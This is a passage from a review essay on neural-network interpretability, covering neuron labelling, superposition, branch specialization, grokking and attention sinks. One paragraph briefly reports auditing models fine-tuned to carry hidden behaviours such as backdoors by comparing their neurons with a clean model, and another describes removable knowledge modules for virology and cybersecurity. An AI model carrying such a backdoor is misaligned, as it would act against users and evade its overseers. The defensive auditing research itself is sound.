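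In the last part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a second test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. New text written from the descriptions also excited neurons more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

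Few earlier descriptions of neurons had passed tests like these, but the 95% is easier to achieve because the comparison passages are random. A passage about Denver is easy to tell from a random one, but much harder to tell from one about Salt Lake City. The 95% is also less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about 16% of the passages the judge flags would excite the neuron.

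### What a neuron adds to the stream

The third study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

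This approach tests superposition quite directly, because each neuron has only one output vector. If a neuron served both cats and cars, its vector would have to contain something of each. Every cat would then add a little "car" to the residual stream, which other neurons would have to cancel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

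The result depends on what the Jacobian lens can detect. Anthropic developed the lens to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and here it was used to translate output vectors into words. A second contribution that the lens could not translate would not be counted. It is also debatable whether the John neuron represents one concept, since it seems to track a name that two very different things share, but the neuron is still easy to understand, which is what matters for anyone trying to read the model.

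Shone and Dunlap also address two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first is that layers seem to represent the same concept differently, which would make a label from one layer useless in the next. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

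### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

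| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Despite the post's title, this doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, which is about how many jobs a pole has, not how many neurons a token requires. All 286,000 neurons could each have a single clear job. But it does show how much work remains after someone labels them. If 3% of those neurons were as obscure as the poles that Cammarata's team could not explain in Qwen3-32B, each token would still involve over 8,000 neurons that nobody understood.

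inneratom-ai also found reasons to think that the model Goodfire chose looks sparser than most. It has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left this expert intact when they removed weak activations. Their rule kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% of all active neurons once the shared expert is included. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

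The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. It sorts the tokens first, so a neuron in one expert never receives most of the text that might reveal a second meaning. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. However, inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

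### Labelled neurons and understood models

Several researchers thought the essay had given a misleading impression of the field. The strongest criticism came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. MIT Technology Review collected these reactions in an article on 19 October, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). All three researchers commented before the studies by Tigges and by Shone came out.

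Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A label describes roughly when a neuron fires, but not how the model combines thousands of neurons to write a proof or refuse a request. Two layers with 10,000 neurons each have 100 million pairs of neurons between them, and a model has many layers. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still understand very little of the computation. Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

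Some evidence about combinations comes from researchers at Transluce. As inneratom-ai point out, they showed in November 2025, almost a year before the essay, that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and sparse if it does so with few parts. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because they expected such circuits to be impractically large. Transluce's result removed that practical objection before anyone had settled the theoretical one.

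The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a useful explanation has to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and should be more informative than reading the prompt. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on glitch tokens that make models behave strangely, on attempts to get around safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to work out within a single prompt. These tests are sensible because a neuron that seems easy to interpret on web pages may do something else on scrambled text. Anthropic's attempt to trace a refusal also failed on scrambled text.

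Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on several safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons competitive with SAEs, without the need to train a dictionary. The test most relevant to safety used models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor find what had changed. Finding such changes is harder than labelling neurons on ordinary text, but this method requires a clean copy of the model, which an auditor may not have.

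### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors believes that transformers use superposition in the residual stream, storing extra features in almost perpendicular directions, but not in MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

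She gives four reasons. If features overlapped everywhere, interference would create too much noise. The residual stream also needs compression much more, because it carries the output of every layer. A network could in principle correct the errors, but she thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Finally, a Goodfire method that divides a network's weights into separate components produced fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. If the network were computing with more features than neurons, one would expect the active components to outnumber the neurons.

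The first and third reasons are consistent with the fact that other researchers have struggled to get toy networks to compute in superposition at all. The fourth is only as reliable as the decomposition method, which could miss components just as SAEs miss features.

Her position would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. SAEs have found real features in the residual stream, where some kind of dictionary is hard to avoid. In MLP layers, the neurons may already be clean, which would make an SAE unnecessary. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's tests, SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they came from. Her position would also explain why modern image networks are clean. Leiphone says ConvNeXt has a legible last layer, and ConvNeXt also has a residual stream, which could hold the overlapping directions while the neurons stay clean.

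Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly predicts that researchers will need different tools for different parts of a model, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a method that finds multidimensional subspaces.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

Most of the remaining disagreement is about why a neuron with two jobs has those two. An easy first step would be to check whether jobs that share a neuron seem related more often than jobs paired at random. Researchers could mix the pairs they found in single neurons with random pairs from different neurons, then ask people who don't know which is which to mark the related ones. If people marked the random pairs nearly as often, the 7% of poles with "two related jobs" would be no evidence for recursive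 generalization. The labelling study of the 90% estimate that inneratom-ai have announced could include this control.

A stronger test would use features that are unrelated by design. Researchers could train small language models on text that includes thousands of invented facts about unrelated subjects, with each fact appearing only rarely. They would then vary the widths of the MLP layers and the residual stream separately, and look for neurons that the model needs for two unrelated facts.

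If neurons store features in superposition, polysemantic neurons should become more common as the MLP layers get narrower. On Cammarata's account, the neurons would instead cover broader groups of similar facts. If Linsefors is right, narrowing the residual stream should make the directions in it overlap more, but narrowing the MLP layers should mostly make the model lose facts. If polysemantic neurons form by accident, some should appear even in wide layers, and they should respond to different pairs of facts each time the model is trained from new random weights.

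## Why similar neurons gather in the same branch of a network

Another puzzle from the Circuits period is branch specialization. When designers divide a layer into branches, neurons with similar functions tend to gather in the same branch, although nothing in the design puts them there. In an ordinary layer, by contrast, a neuron's position doesn't matter, since swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

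A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and cannot use their outputs until the branches rejoin. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced the best-known early example, the image classifier AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split its early layers in two to train it efficiently on two graphics cards, and the halves were not connected until after the second layer. They found that one half of the first layer had black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, while the other half had detectors for broad patches of colour.

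Almost nobody discussed this grouping for nine years. Then *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021), an article in the Circuits series, showed that it also happens deeper in networks.

### Thirty curve neurons in one branch

Most of their evidence comes from InceptionV1, which has nine modules with four branches each. The branch with 5×5 filters is the smallest and often very specialised. In the layer mixed3a, it has 32 of the 256 neurons but all nine that distinguish colour from black and white. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons but all 30 related to curves, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes.

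If each neuron had been assigned to a branch at random, the chance of the first result would be about (1/8)⁹, or one in 130 million, and the chance of the second about (1/5)³⁰, or one in 10²¹. Voss and colleagues noticed the patterns before they calculated the odds, so these figures somewhat overstate the evidence against chance, but no realistic amount of searching would turn up a coincidence as unlikely as the second.

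The calculation rules out chance but doesn't identify a cause. The 5×5 branch also has larger filters than its neighbours, and large filters may suit curves. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features. If filter size fully explained the grouping, one would expect curves in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and colour in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, but they found neither.

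The AlexNet split is the best evidence that specialization recurs. It reappears whenever researchers retrain AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they train on photographs of places instead of objects. The evidence for curve branches is weaker because Voss and colleagues had seen several but carefully described only one. In AlexNet's later layers, they found what looked like dozens of small clusters but could not be sure these weren't noise.

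### How a small lead could grow

Voss and colleagues offer the intuition that a feedback loop causes the grouping. A branch works best when its first half forms features that its second half can use, and the second half builds on those features. If a branch happens to start with slightly more line detectors, it is a better place to build curve detectors, which in turn make more line detectors useful.

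A very simple network shows how this could work. Suppose it has two branches that can both supply a feature whose correct value is 1, and it adds their outputs. Each branch is a chain of layers with one weight per layer, so its output is the product of its weights. The weights all start at 0.2 in one branch and 0.1 in the other, and training changes them in small steps until the outputs add up to 1.

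| Layers in each branch | Outputs before training | Outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.008 and 0.001 | 0.995 and 0.005 |

Each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other weights in its branch, so a strong layer speeds up the growth of the other layers in that branch. With only one layer, this effect is absent, and the stronger branch loses much of its relative lead. With two layers, the ratio between the branches stays the same, and with three, the stronger branch takes over almost completely.

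This explains why one branch might take over a feature, but it explains why similar features end up together only if those features share parts. Once a branch has line detectors for one curve detector, a second curve detector can use them too, which gives it a head start in that branch. The loop therefore predicts that features gather because they are built from the same parts, not merely because a person would call them similar. Voss and colleagues report that the curve branch also has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curves. This fits the prediction, but they did not track the neurons during training to see whether the shared parts came first.

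### Hidden branches

The same groupings recur so reliably that Voss and colleagues suspected they also exist in networks without branches, and that splitting a layer only makes them visible. To test this, they applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the weights between the first two layers of an unbranched network, ignoring the weights' signs. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so the two kinds tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse.

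This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by fineness of detail. The researchers trained a small network with four branches, which specialised in fine black-and-white detail, medium and mostly black-and-white detail, medium colour detail, and coarse colour. The prediction was correct, but it was about which groups exist, and it would have been correct whether or not the feedback loop sorts those groups into branches.

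### Branches that start out identical

Later in 2021, *What Matters in Branch Specialization*, a workshop paper from Harvard, separated the effect of branching from that of filter size. It trained networks to estimate two properties of striped patches, such as the angle of the stripes and the average colour. One branch was convolutional, which suits angles, and the other was fully connected, which suits averages. In all ten training runs, the network relied entirely on the better-suited branch for each task. Removing the fully connected branch left the error on angles unchanged at 0.0074, while removing the convolutional one raised it to 0.3367, as bad as removing both.

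The researchers then used two identical convolutional branches and had the network predict angle and size. The branches still specialised, though less completely. The angle error was 0.008 for the whole network, 0.05 with only the more important branch and 0.27 with only the other. Branches can specialise without having different filters, but different filters can determine which branch specialises in which task. In InceptionV1, something else may make curve neurons gather in one branch, while the 5×5 filters make their branch the likely place.

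Specialization weakened when the network was trained on one task for ten passes through the data before switching to the other. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on the cause, but switching less often also made the whole network about 13 times worse at angles, so the weaker specialization may partly reflect poor training. The paper left the mechanism to future work but guessed that a feedback loop between branches pushes their functions apart, whereas the loop proposed by Voss and colleagues operates within a branch.

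Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, worked out part of the mathematics for identical branches whose outputs are added together. Each branch's training signal is the network's overall error, which all the branches share, multiplied by how strongly that branch's output responds to a change in its weights. Once any branch has learned to handle an input, the shared error falls to near zero, so the other branches get almost no training signal from that input.

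This plausibly explains why branches divide the work, and Brokman and Gilboa's experiments are consistent with it. In a network of 16 small branches that sorted photographs into ten classes, some branches became almost inactive and others specialised in particular classes. One specialised in close-ups of the heads of horses and deer, and another in their whole bodies. But the two factors don't explain why curves are grouped with spirals rather than with colours, and Brokman and Gilboa call their mathematical results preliminary.

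### Back to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders

If InceptionV1 spreads features over several neurons, its neurons could be grouped neatly by branch even though its features are not. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tests this with an SAE trained on all the branches of mixed3b at once. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, as expected, but even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its weight there. Many other features were spread across branches.

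Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search for branch specialization to five later layers, where he called it "still an enigma". He found that the 5×5 branches mostly handle animals, first in particular poses and positions and then by species, though his evidence is selected examples rather than a full survey. In one layer, the 5×5 branch accounts for 40% to 60% of the size of the animal-part features. The branch has only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, but if size means ordinary Euclidean length, a feature spread evenly over the whole layer would already score 35%.

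### Clusters in networks without branches

Researchers did more work on the idea of hidden branches than on branches themselves. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. The researchers then shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the procedure. All the large ImageNet classifiers they tested divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller image networks were mixed and depended on the training method.

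They also tested a possible cause by training networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits always matched and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen at random and the network had to add them, so it helped to process each half separately. Networks trained on the second version differed more from their shuffled copies in how clustered they were. This suggests that clusters form when parts of a task are independent, although these networks' clusters were not cleaner in absolute terms.

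Strong connections within a group of neurons don't show that the group performs a particular function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs from the modularity of an engineered system. However, in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) found that some clusters matter to performance and respond to consistent input features. This supports the idea of hidden branches but doesn't explain how they form.

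### Experts and neuron populations in language models

Mixture-of-experts language models brought back explicit branches, since their experts run in parallel. But experts are a poor test of the original puzzle, because the router gives them different inputs. They also specialize less neatly than their name suggests. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites work showing that models concentrate particular tasks on a few experts, and other work showing that this does not reliably separate subjects.

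Ordinary language models may also contain something like experts. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues (2024), who recovered expert-like groups of neurons from models without a router. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes groups for functions such as programming and writing in a 3-billion-parameter model. When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Because the researchers chose the number of groups, it isn't clear how far the finer divisions reflect the model's own structure, as with splitting in SAEs.

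The largest study is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The domains had largely separate neurons, even though those neurons sat in the same layers and the models had no separate branches.

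The evidence that this separation grows with scale is less clear. The much smaller GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. However, it also failed the reasoning tasks, so the study can't distinguish the effect of size from the effect of being able to do the tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that models keep domains apart because learning one would otherwise disturb another, but they did not test this by changing how a model is trained.

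Looking only at neurons can also miss modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for pairs of subspaces where removing each one damages a different task. They scored the separation on an index where 0 means none. In small recurrent networks with one common activation function, the index was 0.59 for groups of neurons. With another activation function, it was 0.00 for groups of neurons, but 0.37 after rotating the space and 0.47 after a more general linear transformation. So a network can keep two functions separate even when every neuron mixes them. Their results for image and language models point the same way, but are based on which inputs look similar in each subspace rather than on the effects of removing subspaces.

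If functions often separate even without branches, the remaining puzzle is why branches make the separation line up with groups of neurons. A branch boundary restricts which neurons can share parts, so it may force this alignment where it otherwise wouldn't occur.

### Modules by design

Developers can also impose such a structure without understanding why it arises naturally. Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, did this with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added a small module to every MLP layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time. Developers can then delete the module to remove most of the specialised knowledge, or keep it for trusted users.

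In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in its production models, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. The result is weak evidence about natural specialization, because the labels on the training text determine where the knowledge goes.

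In an experiment closer to the old puzzle, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text and let every module learn from that half. Virology knowledge still collected mainly in the virology module. After deletion, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. When they instead filtered out only the labelled text, the figure was 85%. Their explanation is that a module with a head start in a subject absorbs more of what the model later learns about it. This closely resembles the loop of Voss and colleagues, but Roland and colleagues say they have not investigated it directly.

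### A puzzle the field left behind

Krizhevsky and colleagues noticed the pattern in 2012. Voss and colleagues stated it as a general puzzle in April 2021 and offered the leading explanation in the same article. None of the later studies described here tested that explanation by interfering with the loop in a full-sized network. The evidence for it therefore remains at the lower grades: it fits the known cases and has led to one successful prediction about hidden groups.

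This puzzle seems to have stayed unsolved more from neglect than from difficulty. The direct follow-up consists of a workshop paper, a preliminary analysis, an appendix and a short paper by one researcher. Voss and colleagues noted in 2021 that explicitly branched image models were becoming less common, and soon afterwards most of the field was studying transformers. The missing experiments would take little compute by current standards, since InceptionV1 is small and the Harvard networks were tiny. Researchers have worked throughout these years on the broader question of why functions separate in unbranched networks, but they haven't agreed on a cause, so that question may be hard.

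A direct test would start by retraining InceptionV1 with identical filters in every branch, to see whether curve detectors still gather in one of them. Researchers could then plant a few line detectors in a randomly chosen branch early in training. If the loop explanation is right, curve detectors should form in that branch, and freezing the first half of the branch at random weights should weaken the effect. GRAM allows a similar test in language models, by varying how much labelled text a module sees before the labels are removed. If these experiments gave a clear answer within a few months, that would mean the puzzle had stayed unsolved because of neglect. If curve detectors still gathered, but regardless of where the line detectors were planted, the leading explanation would be wrong and the puzzle harder than it looks.

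## Two puzzles that were solved within two years

Polysemantic neurons, dark matter and branch specialization have all stayed open for years. Judging the field by these alone would make progress look too slow, because it leaves out the puzzles that were solved quickly. Researchers explained two other puzzles much faster. One was why small networks can suddenly learn arithmetic long after they have memorised their training examples. The other was why language models put so much of their attention on the first token of a text.

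### Arithmetic learned late

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues published *Grokking*, in which they trained small transformers on part of the table for a modular operation and tested them on the rest. In their most striking run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to master the other half. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

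This raises the questions of what the network computes once it generalises and why it takes so long to generalise. A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) answered the first question almost completely for one small network, a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113 and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

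### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combines the two inputs as in these identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, which represents 2.

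Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6.

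### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found that these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. They then tested the explanation by removing individual frequencies from the output. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. They also found ten directions in the MLP neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and tried keeping or removing all ten.

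| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. Keeping only the parts in the explanation made the network slightly better than the original. The explanation therefore meets coverage, the highest of the four grades of evidence, which no explanation of a large model has come close to meeting.

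Why the network's test accuracy rose when it did is less settled. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the algorithm developed during training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation algorithm between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its test accuracy rose suddenly only after that, as it discarded what it had memorised. They attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the rotation algorithm, which needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

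However, Power and colleagues had used no weight decay in their most striking run. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, so something else presumably regularised the earlier run. Findings also differ on when the algorithm forms. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks without attention and found the correct algorithm largely in place during memorisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found the key frequencies unused in that phase.

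### The clock and the pizza

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could add in a different way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights so the network could not use them to multiply, it seemed to learn another algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the points on the circle that represent the two inputs. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is at 210 degrees, halfway out from the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies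 on every such line and therefore doesn't identify the answer.

The two algorithms therefore predict different scores. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

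This was a problem for the universality claim in *Zoom In*, because even tiny networks seemed to learn different algorithms for the same sums.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, so each frequency instead narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent candidates, and the correct answer is the one that fits every frequency. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this closely.

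Later that year, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and one of their Pizza networks, both downloaded, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons for a given frequency formed a disc, the shape expected from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

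The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) nevertheless look like Clocks on Zhong and colleagues' main measure. They score between 0.976 and 0.990, compared with 0.85 for the original Clock network and 0.17 for the original Pizza network. That measure uses only the final output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the neurons' inputs, so both results may be correct.

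He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out another gap in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Earlier work had shown that each neuron settles on one frequency, but had not fully explained how the neurons combine to produce a reliable answer. They observe that neurons with the same frequency spread out evenly around the circle in trained networks, and prove that this spread lets the neurons' errors cancel. They also show that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one dominates. Explaining one network's algorithm had taken a year, but a general theory was still taking shape three years later.

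### Attention on the first token

A transformer's attention head decides how much information each token takes from itself and from the tokens before it. It gives each of these tokens a score x and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (sum of e^(xⱼ) over all the tokens)

The weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant.

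Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found the puzzle while trying to run chatbots on endless conversations, as described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To save memory, they had Llama-2-13B keep only the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed something in those positions, but it made little difference what it was.

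They called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens and none is relevant. If every token scores 0, the head mixes in a little information from each. But if the first token scores 10, it gets 96% of the weight. Other researchers found that the first token typically passes on very little information, so the head then does almost nothing. When a relevant token appears with a score of 15, it gets 99% of the weight and the head becomes active. The first token is a convenient default because every later token can attend to it.

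Xiao and colleagues' test of this explanation was inconclusive. They trained a small model with 1 added to the denominator of softmax, which lets the attention weights add up to less than 1, but the model still worked best when they kept several initial tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes other work in which the same change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

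### Taking softmax away

Thirteen months after Xiao and colleagues' report, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) provided much better evidence in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks, and most models had them on random tokens as well as ordinary text. In the small models they trained themselves, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each attention weight separately, models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks.

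The researchers changed the supposed cause during training, and the pattern disappeared. Polysemanticity in real language models still lacks a test like this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) later added a proof for a simple task in which a head should act only after a trigger. A one-layer softmax model can solve the task only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger, but a model with ReLU attention can solve it without a sink.

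### What sinks are for

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the tokens could become hard to tell apart. A sink lets a head skip the mixing. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a prompt spread much further through the model when they first removed the special token that marks the start of the text.

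That experiment has a weakness, because a model that has always seen the start token may malfunction without it for other reasons. In one of Barbero and colleagues' small models, removing the token nearly tripled the loss, from 2.69 to 7.56. They avoided this problem in another experiment by training models on the same amount of text in passages of different lengths. Models trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had many, as the theory predicts.

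The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with very strong sinks rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. But Gu and colleagues, who used a looser threshold, had found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families.

Sinks do not seem to be essential for a good model. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can shut off a head's output. Models trained with the gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sinks and performed better than those without it. This fits the view that heads need some way to do nothing, and use a sink if the design offers no alternative. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed sinks without making models worse at predicting text. They also suppressed the massive activations that often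 occur on the same tokens, and the sinks remained, so sinks do not require massive activations.

Softmax may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a type of model that has no softmax attention. Its measure was adapted to fit a different architecture, however, so the two effects may not be the same. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that some recent work on models that process images and text argues that sinks carry useful global information, which would mean they do more than switch heads off.

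The start date is also debatable. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers had described the same pattern in 2019, calling it "null attention" or a "no-op". The decisive experiment came about five years after that. Counting from Xiao and colleagues is reasonable because they measured how much the effect mattered and proposed a cause that others could test, but the puzzle meets the two-year limit only if we count from their paper.

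### What made these puzzles tractable

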